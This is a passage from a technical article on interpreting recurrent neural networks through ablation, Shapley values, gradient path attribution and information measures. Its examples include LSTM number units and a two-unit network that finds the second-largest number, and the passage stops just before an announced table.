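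Sign conventions differ. The software library candle-mi, which runs both sweeps on AlgZoo's ReLU RNNs, uses the change in accuracy instead of the damage, so backups get a negative score. The word "redundancy" is also used for opposite patterns. In candle-mi it means backups, whose joint removal does more damage than the two separate removals combined. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for a non-recurrent model of gene activity, where removing two features together had only 0.74 times their separate effects combined.

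Pair sweeps still miss a job that any one of three units can do, since removing two leaves the third. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced a more general method, based on the Shapley value from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is how much performance falls when that unit is removed, averaged over every possible order of removing all the units one by one. For the two backups in the table, the first removal has no effect and the second lowers performance by 50 points, so each unit gets 25. Two units that are both needed also get 25 each, because the first removal lowers performance by 50 points and the second has no further effect. The Shapley value therefore shows that backups matter, but the interaction score is still needed to tell the two cases apart.

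Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a case like the table's last row in a small network that plays Space Invaders. One output neuron stands for taking no action. An input excites it, and an inhibitory connection to itself limits its activity. Cutting that self-connection did more damage than any other single ablation, because the neuron then overrode the other actions and the player froze. But removing the whole neuron, including its self-connection, did almost no harm, and cutting the input along with the self-connection restored performance. Ablating single units had therefore made the neuron look irrelevant, whereas Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders ranked it first.

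The same approach can divide a network's output among its units at every time step. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) did this for a 36-unit RNN with random recurrent weights and a trained readout in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed a lot to the output. The readout weights and the interactions between units can greatly amplify a small signal. The arbitrary scale of ReLU units doesn't explain the mismatch, because these were tanh units.

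A group of units can matter even when no single unit does. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) describes a 50-unit recurrent network in which ablating any one unit had no significant effect. Removing about 20 fast-oscillating units left accuracy high, but removing the slowly changing units first did much more harm. When many units share a feature, an experimenter can also remove the direction they share. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) did this in a non-recurrent network, and Saha and colleagues did it at every time step of an RNN.

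### The number units of a language model

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues switched off each unit of the 1,300-unit language model in turn by setting it to zero. The model has two layers of 650 LSTM units, and other researchers had trained it only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. With each unit off, Lakretz and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement on 600 generated sentences for each combination of sentence type and singular or plural nouns. After "the boy near the cars", for example, the model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet". The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

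| Start of sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy… | 100 | – | – |
| The boys… | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately… | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately… | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the car… | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars… | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars… | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car… | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |

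Accuracy in the hardest cases, where a noun of the other grammatical number stands between the subject and the verb, consistently fell close to chance (50%) only when unit 776 or unit 988 was switched off. Switching off unit 776 affected accuracy only for plural subjects, and switching off unit 988 affected it only for singular ones.

The network still handled the easiest sentences after any single unit was removed, because other units also carry number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all units except 776 and 988, then applied it to later words in the hard sentences. It was right for several words but wrong around the second noun, because these other units had switched to that noun's number. Ten units in the second layer behaved this way and had suitable output weights. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences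 significantly more than removing random sets of ten. These units can replace 776 and 988 only when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb.

The two number units use their gates to keep the first noun's number until the verb. When a singular subject arrives, unit 988's input gate i opens and its forget gate f closes, so the new content replaces the old. From then until the verb, f stays near 1 and i near 0, so the cell keeps its value when the second noun arrives. The forget gate has to stay very close to 1. At f = 0.98, a cell retains 90% of its content after five words, but at f = 0.8 it retains only 33%. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit stores "singular" as a negative value and has negative weights to singular verb forms, so the product is positive and raises their probability. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

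Unit 1150 appears to give the gates the signal they require that the verb is still to come. Its activity is positive from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and drops sharply afterwards. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average. So while unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0.

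The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units. Lakretz and colleagues found it by training a regression to predict how many phrases were open at each word and looking for units with unusually large weights, after the single-unit sweep had not identified it. Removing all of these syntax units together reduced accuracy significantly more than removing random sets of units on most of the tests with an intervening noun. But this doesn't show the effect of unit 1150 alone, and they infer its role from its activity and connections. Ablating it alone and recording the gates of the number units would be a stronger test.

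### What the replications changed

Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings also held for versions of the model with other random starting weights and settings. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger replication in Italian, using 20 models that differed only in their starting weights. In every model, at least one ablation significantly reduced performance, but none reduced it to chance. In the one Italian model that was already public, removing the most important unit reduced accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects followed by a plural noun.

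They then ranked each model's units by how much damage removing each one alone caused, and removed the top units together, up to ten at a time. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, every model fell to chance with the loss of fewer than four units, and on average two were enough. A very small set of units therefore still carried the information, but no single unit was indispensable. The smallest set whose removal reduces a model to chance might be smaller or contain other units, because the ranking puts a unit last if another can fully compensate for its loss.

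As they removed more units, accuracy in these cases dropped to about 10%, far below chance, because the networks chose the singular verb almost every time. The remaining units may have followed the second noun, which was singular. But accuracy fell less for singular subjects followed by a plural noun, so the networks also seem to treat singular as the default. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), which traced the contributions of individual words through the English model, also found default reasoning about number. If singular is the default, setting a unit to zero isn't neutral when that unit is active only for plural subjects, because the rest of the network then receives the same signal as it would for a singular subject.

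The models also differed in how their units stored number. The English model had one unit for singular and another for plural, but in seven of the Italian models the top unit stored both, with opposite signs. Gender agreement between nouns and adjectives depended on similarly few units. Removing three units lowered average accuracy to between 52% and 56%, with no sign of a default gender.

The Italian study also tested the ablation result on intact networks. If only a few units can carry grammatical number past another noun, a network should fail when it has to carry two numbers at once, as in "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". The public model usually chose the right form for the outer verb ("avoids"). But when the two subjects differed in number, more often than not it wrongly made the inner verb ("loves") agree with the outer subject. This is good evidence that the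 network normally relies on these units, because no unit's activity was replaced and so a misleading replacement value can't explain the errors.

Later work has extended the approach to larger sets of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the top 1% of units for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven large language models and found that different kinds of agreement share units.

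### Averages that hide a specialised unit

Lakretz and colleagues also tested the English model on a mixed set of sentences from real text. Removing the plural unit, 776, reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit, 988, reduced it by less than 10 points. A sweep that used only this test would have understated the importance of unit 988. If 5% of the sentences in a test have a singular subject followed by a plural noun, a loss of 33 points on those sentences lowers the overall score by less than two points. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of input avoids this problem.

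Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, showed the same problem in a 50-unit LSTM that labels words as parts of names of people, places, organisations and other things. For each label, they ranked the units by how much more each unit contributed to the label's score on words that received the label than on other words. They then zeroed the units one by one in that order. Accuracy on that label dropped quickly, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Some units contributed to more than one label. Unit 38, for example, ranked high both for the first word of a place name and for later words in the names of organisations, and zeroing it lowered accuracy on both.

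Researchers can also score two abilities separately to test whether they depend on different units. The strongest evidence is a double dissociation, in which removing one unit harms ability X but spares Y, while removing another does the reverse. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for one in a network that reads the sounds of a word with one LSTM layer of 128 units and reproduces them with another. They compared familiar words with invented ones, since psychologists often assume that people repeat familiar words from memory and unfamiliar ones by rule. No ablation harmed familiar words much more than invented ones. Errors on both rose together, usually slightly more for invented words. This does not rule out separate mechanisms, since each could have backup units that keep it working when a single unit is removed.

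Most of these ablations left the error rate below 20%, but removing unit 49 raised it to as much as 80%. Without this unit, the network stopped too early, so it failed mainly on long words and lost their endings. Unit 49 may therefore help control when the network stops, without necessarily storing the sounds. Zero may also happen to resemble the unit's normal activity at the end of a word, in which case much of the damage would be spoofing. Repeating the ablation with the mean or the best constant in place of zero would help distinguish these explanations.

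## How can information be followed through units and over time?

An ablation can show that a network depends on a unit, but not how information reached the unit or where it went next. To trace these routes, researchers mainly use derivatives to follow a small change in an input through the units to the output, or information theory to find which units hold the answer at each time step.

### The chain rule as a sum over paths

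In a plain RNN, if unit i's activity rises by a tiny amount ε, the total input to unit j at the next step rises by W_ji ε. Unit j's activity then rises by φ′_j W_ji ε, where φ′_j is the slope of φ at unit j's current input. To follow the change along one path, one multiplies the local effects:

influence of a path = U_a φ′_a × W_ba φ′_b × … × W_kj φ′_k × V_k

A path might enter the network at unit a, move to unit b and eventually leave through unit k. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is found by multiplying the derivatives along each path and adding these products over all paths. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, credit this form of the rule to Bauer (1974).

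In the three-unit adding network with recurrent weights of 1/3, the influences of the 27 paths add up to 1, so raising the first input by 1 raises the output by 1. The slopes are all 1 because every unit is active, and ReLU has a slope of 1 for active units. An inactive unit has a slope of 0, which blocks every path through it at that step. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, and its slope shrinks towards 0 as the unit's output approaches -1 or 1.

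A product of matrices gives the sum over all 1.1 trillion paths through a 16-unit network in ten steps:

∂y/∂x(1) = V D₁₀ W D₉ W … D₂ W D₁ U

Each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the units' slopes at one step. Working from right to left requires keeping track of at most 16 numbers at a time, one for the total influence that has reached each unit. The calculation takes about 2,500 multiplications. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, does the same calculation starting from the output.

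Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, used a simpler sum that leaves out the slopes, so the paths with k recurrent connections add up to V Wᵏ U for every input. They trained networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs to report the means of four groups of noisy inputs over five steps. The ideal solution connects inputs to outputs only within a group. The correlation with this pattern, averaged over ten networks, was 0.99 for a weighted sum over paths of all available lengths and 0.24 for the recurrent weights alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair because hidden units have no natural order, so W could keep the groups apart without forming blocks that line up with the inputs.

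Separating paths by length also shows how the network treats inputs of different ages. When Sharma and colleagues alternated signal and noise, the group pattern was clear at the path lengths that carried signals and weak at the others. However, a sum over paths that leaves out the slopes shows only which routes the weights make available, and a particular input may not use them all.

### Finding the strongest path

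The same total influence can come from one path or from millions. Following the largest weight at each step can miss the strongest path. Suppose an input connects to unit 4 with weight 0.9 and to unit 9 with weight 0.5, and these units connect to the output with weights 0.1 and 0.8, respectively. The path through unit 4 has an influence of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the path through unit 9 has an influence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

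Dynamic programming solves this by storing the strongest path so far to every unit. At the next step, each of the 16 units has 16 candidate paths, one through each previous unit, and the algorithm keeps the one with the largest absolute product. It can discard the other 15 because any continuation would multiply all 16 products by the same factor. Du and colleagues show that this takes the same steps as backpropagation, with a maximum in place of each sum. Finding the most positive path requires storing both the most positive and the most negative path to each unit, because two negative weights make a positive product.

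Du and colleagues also measure how widely influence is spread across paths. They compute the entropy of the paths' shares of the total absolute influence, then raise e to the power of that entropy, as in the effective rank, to get an effective number of paths. This number is 27 for the adding network and 1 for a network with a single working path. Their results clearly contradicted their prediction that small transformers would spread influence over more paths on harder tasks.

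The shortcut fails when researchers want the strongest path on average over many inputs, as they often do. The slopes differ between inputs, so a path that looks weak halfway through may turn out to be the strongest on average. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that computes an upper limit on what any continuation of a partial path could contribute, and always extends the path with the highest limit. Once a complete path's contribution exceeds every remaining limit, that path must be the strongest. On a laptop, the search found the strongest paths among about 10²⁸ in a feedforward network with 12 layers of 128 units, but its speed is not guaranteed in the worst case.

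### The route of grammatical number

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of paths in a recurrent network, which it lists one by one. It examines how the subject's grammatical number affects the choice of verb form in the 1,300-unit model where Lakretz and colleagues had found two number units by ablation.

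They measured the output as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. As input, they compared the subject's word vector with a "neutral" vector halfway between those of its singular and plural forms, such as "boy" and "boys". They moved from the neutral vector to the actual one in small steps, averaged the derivatives along the way, and multiplied the average by the difference between the two vectors. This attribution equals the change in the output, and the chain rule divides it exactly among paths.

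To keep the number of paths manageable, the analysis treated each gate, cell state and output as a single node for a whole layer at one time step. Each path therefore combines routes through up to 650 units per layer. The number of paths still rises from 16, when the verb immediately follows the subject, to 41,561, when a prepositional phrase and an adverb come between them.

The same path, which Lu and colleagues call the primary path, had the largest average attribution in every type of sentence. Information on this path enters the first layer's cell as new candidate content, then passes through that layer's output to the second layer's cell. It stays there until the verb arrives, when the second layer's output carries it to the verb's score. The table gives the path's share of all positive attribution, meaning attribution that favours the correct verb.

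| Words between subject and verb | Paths from the subject | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

A noun in the prepositional phrase affects the verb through an equivalent path. If the noun's number differs from the subject's, its attribution is usually negative, and the model makes a mistake when this negative attribution outweighs the subject's contribution.

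Lu and colleagues then divided the part of the primary path inside the second layer's cell into 650 paths, one for each unit. Two units, 776 and 988, stood out in every type of sentence. Lakretz and colleagues had found the same two, which is good evidence that the result isn't an artifact of either method.

The methods give different results on some details. In the ablations, unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, but both have high attribution whatever the subject's number. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for every gate. Influence may also pass through a plural unit when the subject is singular, since the unit's activity may fall as the subject moves from neutral to singular.

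They also differ on the easiest sentences, where neither ablation reduced accuracy much. Lu and colleagues found that these two units were the only important ones there too, and concluded that ablation had missed them. The two results are compatible, however, because accuracy depends only on which verb form scores higher. A unit can account for much of the difference in scores without its removal changing which form that is.

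### Does the primary path carry most of the effect?

In the longest sentences, 93% to 97% of the positive attribution lies outside the primary path, which is primary only in having the largest share of any single path. Lu and colleagues describe the overall contribution of the other paths as insignificant compared with the primary path's, but the shares alone do not support this.

These shares are hard to interpret because other paths can cancel each other. Suppose the primary path contributes +5, the other positive paths +45 and the negative paths −44. The primary path has a 10% share of the positive total, but removing it would reduce the net effect from 6 to 1. The share also depends on how finely one divides the network, since splitting the other nodes creates more positive and negative paths that cancel.

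Lu and colleagues therefore tested the path by fixing selected gates and candidate contents at their average values and measuring how often the model still chose the correct verb. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for sentences with a prepositional phrase. Each column heading gives the grammatical number of the subject, then that of the second noun.

| Intervention | Singular, singular | Singular, plural | Plural, singular | Plural, plural | Mean |
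|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 74 | 80 | 97 | 87 |
| Keep only the subject's primary path | 71 | 75 | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| Remove the subject's primary path | 77 | 36 | 24 | 66 | 51 |
| Remove the second noun's primary path | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Remove both nouns' primary paths | 66 | 64 | 34 | 39 | 51 |

With only the subject's path intact, the model was 70% accurate, keeping a little over half of the intact model's advantage over chance. In the longer sentences with an adverb, it was 69% accurate, compared with 96% for the intact model, and kept about two fifths of the advantage. A path with 3–10% of the positive attribution can therefore support much of the behaviour, though far from all of it.

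Removing the subject's path reduced average accuracy to 51%. Accuracy was fairly high when the second noun had the same number as the subject and far below chance when it didn't, so the model's verb choice depended mostly on the second noun and was not random. When both nouns' paths were removed, the model chose the singular verb in 61% to 66% of cases, which fits the evidence from ablation that singular is the default.

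The removal test also blocks more than the primary path. To remove the path, Lu and colleagues fixed the candidate contents of both layers at the subject's time step. This blocks the many other routes through these nodes, including those that stay in the first layer for several words before moving to the second. The near-chance accuracy therefore shows that information about the subject has to enter through these nodes, but not that it has to follow the primary path afterwards. The test that keeps only the primary path is better evidence about that path, because fixing everything else blocks the alternatives.

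### What derivatives miss

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and a large change may have a completely different effect. Suppose a tanh unit receives an input of 5. Its activity is 0.9999 and its slope is 0.00018, so the derivative predicts that reducing the input to zero would lower the activity by 0.0009. The activity would actually fall by 0.9999. This problem is called saturation. Averaging the slope over the whole range from 0 to 5 gives about 0.2, which predicts the right change. Lu and colleagues therefore average along a line from the neutral vector. The result then depends on the starting point, much as the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value.

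Researchers have measured the resulting errors in language models without recurrence. They replaced an activity with its value on another input and compared the actual effect to an estimate, the change in activity multiplied by the derivative. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. Accounting for the curvature of the output improves such estimates. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error is a quadratic term, which one can compute without testing each replacement separately. In a small RNN, it is easy enough to make each replacement and measure its effect directly.

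Cancellation causes a different kind of error. If a unit raises the output by 10 through one path and lowers it by 10 through another, its total derivative is zero even though the unit is part of the computation. Some of the worst misses in *AtP* (2024), which studied language models, were components of this kind. The direct effect on the output was more than 5 times the total effect for one of them and more than 12 times for another.

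Path attributions can reveal large contributions that cancel in a unit's total effect. Liu and colleagues studied a unit in the first layer of a digit-recognition network that was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". They divided its effect among the 16,384 paths leading from it through the next two layers. The small total was the sum of large positive and negative contributions, about as strong as those that produced the same unit's large effects on other scores. This was a feedforward network chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such cancellation occurs in RNNs.

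Influence paths can also miss units that control a memory but don't change with its content. In an LSTM, the forget gate f multiplies a small change in a cell's content at each step. The gate therefore affects the strength of the path from the subject's number to the verb, but a unit that holds the gate open need not lie on that path. For example, unit 1150 appears to keep the gates of the two number units in their storage state for both singular and plural subjects. To the extent that its activity is the same for both, the influence of number can't pass through it, even if the memory depends heavily on it.

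### Measuring relayed information

A different approach starts by measuring the information the units hold. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a block is equally likely to be bright or dark, a unit that perfectly records the block's brightness has one bit of information about it.

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, use this idea to score a set of units Y_R by its relay information:

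I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

Relay information is the information that the input, the output and the set Y_R share but that the remaining units, Y_0, do not contain. To rank individual units, the procedure starts with all of them in Y_R. It tries moving each unit in Y_R to Y_0, keeps the move that leaves the most relay information in Y_R, and repeats until one unit is left in Y_R. This takes 78 evaluations for 12 units, compared with 4,096 possible subsets.

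Such a greedy procedure can miss the best set. Hintze and Adami compared its choice with all the subsets of hidden units in feedforward networks that had 20 hidden units and were trained to recognise digits. Fewer than 0.9% of subsets relayed at least as much information as the chosen one. The procedure can fail when two groups of units hold the same information, because there is then no good basis for choosing between them.

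They also compared relay information with the damage from setting units to zero. One network was assembled from ten small ones, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise a single digit, so they knew in advance which units recognised which digit. In that network, relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in damage. It explained at least 45% in a second network, which was trained on all ten digits together and spread information over many units. Some units in this second network ranked high as relays even though removing any one of them caused little loss of information, probably because others held the same information.

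Although the measure includes the output, it doesn't necessarily show which information the network uses, because it depends only on recorded values. For example, it gives all three units the same score in the adding network that reads out unit 1 alone.

Networks can retain information after it stops being relevant to their task. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, trained 200-unit networks to remember two colours until a cue indicated which one to report. The other colour was then irrelevant, but classifiers could still use the hidden state to distinguish pairs of its possible values with 98% accuracy.

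Calculating mutual information also requires simplifying the activity. Hintze and Adami reduced each unit's activity to two values, high and low. Suppose a unit's activity can be −1, −0.2, 0.2 or 1, where the sign represents brightness and the distance from zero represents size. Splitting these values into high and low preserves the brightness but loses the size.

### Information that moves between units

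*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) applied the measure to plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 units each. In one task, the network had to remember whether each of three sensor readings was above or below average. In the other, it had to report the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. The network received empty inputs for one to five steps before it had to answer. The length of this delay was fixed for some networks and varied randomly for others. For every combination of network type, task and delay condition, Hintze and colleagues trained 20 networks to at least 98% accuracy.

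They first checked the ranking by setting groups of units to zero after the last informative input. In all three types of network, removing the units that ranked highest for one property, such as size, damaged the network's report of that property more than its reports of the others. Information about each property was spread over several units, and many units carried information about more than one property.

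Hintze and colleagues then calculated the relay information at successive time steps. In the GRUs and LSTMs, information settled within about three steps and then stayed in the same units. In plain RNNs trained on a fixed delay, it kept moving between units. Plain RNNs trained on varied delays kept it in place, much as the gated networks did.

The delay matters partly because the readout weights are the same at every step. With a fixed delay, the information only needs to be in the units the readout uses when the answer is due, and it can be anywhere before that. If the answer may be due at any of five steps, the readout has to be able to use the information at all five, and the simplest way to achieve this is to keep the information in the same units.

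These networks answered at least 98% of trials correctly, so the movement was reliable enough for the delay they had learned. Hintze and colleagues describe it as random diffusion and see it as a sign that plain RNNs struggle to preserve information, but sequential activity can be an effective form of memory. *Neural Mechanisms of Working Memory Accuracy Revealed by Recurrent Neural Networks* also reports that networks trained on fixed delays are much more likely to have units whose activity peaks at particular times. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes two mechanisms that can produce such sequences, one based on slow movement through the state space and the other on a repeating cycle.

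Varying the delay during training doesn't always have a large effect on where information is held. Piwek and colleagues trained classifiers to read colours at one time step and tested them at others. The classifiers were 62% accurate for networks trained on varied delays and 59% accurate for those trained on a fixed delay (chance was 50%), so the code was only slightly more stable with varied delays. However, the fixed-delay networks failed when the delay changed, and their average error rose from 16 degrees on the colour wheel to more than 80.

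### A dominant unit at one time step

When information moves between units, the unit that matters most can change from step to step. The three-unit chain passes a pulse from one unit to the next. If the readout uses only unit 3, ablating a unit (setting it to zero) removes the share of the answer shown in the table.

| Ablated unit | At step 1 only | At step 2 only | At step 3 only | Throughout |
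|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Unit 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Unit 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At any one time step, a single unit carries all the information. Ablating each unit at every step would make all three look equally important, while ablating each only at step 2 would make only unit 2 look important. A claim that unit 2 is dominant in this network therefore needs to specify the time step.

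This matters less for units 776 and 988 of the language model, because the distance from subject to verb varies between sentences and the units' gates keep the content in the same cell until the verb. A lasting dominant unit is therefore more likely in a network with gates or varied delays than in a plain RNN trained on a fixed delay.

The knockouts Hintze and colleagues report come from networks trained on varied delays, where information mostly stays in place, so they don't show that the moving information in the fixed-delay networks produces the answer. One could test this by setting each unit to zero at each step of the delay separately. For a 12-unit network with a five-step delay, that would take 60 ablations.

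## What do the methods say about a two-unit network that can be solved by hand?

When dimension counts, ablations and path analyses disagree about a trained network with hundreds of units, it is hard to tell which method is right because nobody knows the full computation. A network with two units is small enough to solve exactly, so we can check each method's result against what the network does.

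### A trained network with ten weights

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026. Its RNNs and transformers have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the full collection has 6,960 weight files, according to candle-mi's documentation. ARC has spent by far the most time on the RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number per step and have one output for each position, and the position with the largest output is the network's answer. For the sequence 3, 9, 5, the third output should be the largest, because 5 is the second-largest number.

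With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's trained network for this case has two ReLU units and ten weights: two from the input, four between the units and four in the readout. It has no biases (constants added to a unit's input). When x₀ and x₁ are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the network gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 trials.

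To explain this accuracy, ARC first rescales the units so that their input weights are +1 for unit 1 and −1 for unit 2, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Each unit then inhibits itself with a weight between −1 and 0, and excites the other unit with a weight of at least 1. Unit 1 raises the first output and lowers the second, while unit 2 does the opposite.

Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, unit 1 holds x₀ and unit 2 is silent. At the second step, the inputs to the two units are:

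unit 1: x₁ − p x₀

unit 2: r x₀ − x₁

Here p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. If x₁ is well above x₀, only unit 1 is active, and the network correctly chooses the first position. If x₁ is well below x₀, only unit 2 is active, and the network chooses the second. If the two numbers are close, both units are active, and the answer depends on which unit has the stronger effect on the outputs. The same three cases occur when x₀ is negative.

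The plane of possible inputs therefore divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second output minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive numbers a₀ and a₁. In the four outer wedges, the relative size of a₀ and a₁ guarantees the right answer. In the two wedges around the line x₀ = x₁, the network is accurate only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The mismatch tilts the network's decision boundary away from the line. The network gives the wrong answer for inputs between the boundary and the line, which make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about 1 in 13,000.

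ARC considers this a full understanding of the network. In its view, explaining a network's performance means deducing an estimate of that performance from the weights. An equally good estimate from sampling would take tens of thousands of examples. A network with this error rate has about a 46% chance of making no mistakes on 10,000 examples. Candle-mi's documentation reports that a two-unit AlgZoo network scored 100% on a test of that size, but this can't show that the network is perfect.

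ARC also measures, in bits, how much coincidence the explanation assumes. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in the outer wedges for 4, and finding them nearly equal in the two middle wedges for 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training needed to produce the network. If so, the explanation leaves nothing surprising about the network's accuracy.

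### An exact version

The same analysis led ARC to a set of weights that never gives a wrong answer:

| | From the input | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| To unit 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| To the first output | | +1 | −1 |
| To the second output | | −1 | +1 |

After the first step, the hidden state is (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)). Unit 1 minus unit 2 equals x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative. The recurrent weights therefore send −x₀ to unit 1 and x₀ to unit 2. Adding the second input gives the final state:

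h = (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))

The readout subtracts one unit from the other, so the outputs are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. For example, if x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 0.5, the state is (2, 0) after the first step and (0, 1.5) after the second. The outputs are −1.5 and 1.5, and the network correctly chooses the second position.

Here p and r are both 1, so the two middle wedges have zero width and exactly one unit is active at each step (apart from ties, which have zero probability). According to candle-mi, two units over two steps can have at most 16 on-off patterns, but this network uses only four.

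The network needs to keep just one number at each step, first x₀ and then the difference between x₁ and x₀. It uses two units because a ReLU unit's output can't be negative. Unit 1 stores the number when it is positive, and unit 2 stores its size when it is negative.

### Two dimensions of activity, one direction in use

The difference x₁ − x₀ has a variance of 2. Each unit's final activity is zero half the time, and it has a mean of 1/√π (about 0.56) and a variance of 1 − 1/π (about 0.68). The units are never active together, so their covariance is −1/π (about −0.32).

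The principal components are the direction (1, −1), along which one unit rises as the other falls, and the direction (1, 1), along which they rise together. Their variances are 0.68 + 0.32 = 1.00 and 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The participation ratio is therefore:

PR = (1.00 + 0.36)² / (1.00² + 0.36²) ≈ 1.64

The first component holds 73% of the variance, so both an 80% and a 95% threshold give a count of two. But the readout and the recurrent weights use only the difference between the units, the direction (1, −1). An experimenter could fix the activity along (1, 1), which holds the other 27% of the variance, at any value at both steps without changing any output. Fixing the activity along (1, −1) at zero would make the outputs equal on every input and reduce the network to guessing.

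The extra dimension comes from the final ReLU. The inputs to the two units are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the pair always lies on a line. The ReLU bends this line into an L, with one arm along each unit's axis. PCA on these pre-ReLU inputs gives a participation ratio of exactly 1, which matches the rank of the recurrent weights.

The figure of 1.64 is also partly arbitrary because ReLU units can be rescaled. Multiplying unit 1's activity by 10 would reduce the figure to 1.02. ARC's rescaling avoids this problem by fixing the size of the input weights. candle-mi does the same by dividing each unit's activity by the size of its input weight, but it can't do this for a unit whose input weight is zero.

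### How a tie rule creates a dominant unit

Suppose an experimenter holds unit 1 at zero at both steps. After the first step, unit 2 still records x₀ if x₀ is negative, but the network loses x₀ if it is positive. At the second step, unit 2 is active only when x₁ is less than both x₀ and zero. This happens on 3/8 of inputs, and the network gets all of them right.

On the other 5/8, both units are silent and both outputs are exactly zero, so the two positions tie. The correct answer is the first position on four of these eighths and the second position on the remaining one. If the software resolves ties in favor of the first position, accuracy is 3/8 + 4/8, or 87.5%.

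Holding unit 2 at zero also produces ties on 5/8 of inputs, but the correct answer is now the second position in four-fifths of these ties. The same tie rule therefore gives an accuracy of 3/8 + 1/8, or 50%. Unit 2 looks indispensable and unit 1 looks minor, even though the network treats them symmetrically. Breaking ties at random gives an accuracy of 3/8 + 5/16, or 68.75%, whichever unit is held at zero.

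The tie rule is easy to overlook because it is usually built into the software. candle-mi replaces its stored best output only when a later output is strictly larger, so ties go to the first position. Its ablation sweep uses the same rule and would rank unit 2 far above unit 1 in this network. If ties went to the last position, the two accuracies would swap and unit 1 would become the "dominant" one. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.argmax*, which finds the largest output, also returns the first position in a tie. But in the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6.0 reported that it returned the last position when all values were equal. Someone replied that, as far as they remembered, version 1.7 had fixed this.

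These ties don't depend on the exact version's round numbers. The trained network has no biases either, so both its outputs are zero whenever an ablation leaves both units silent. Given the ranges of its weights, zeroing one unit throughout would cause ties on half to five eighths of inputs.

Shapley values also depend on the tie-breaking rule, because they are computed from the same accuracies. Removing both units leaves 50% accuracy under either rule. When ties go to the first position, the Shapley values are 6.25 percentage points for unit 1 and 43.75 for unit 2. When ties are broken at random, each unit's value is 25 points.

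### What the units contribute at each step

Changing the replacement value and the time step helps show what each unit does. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

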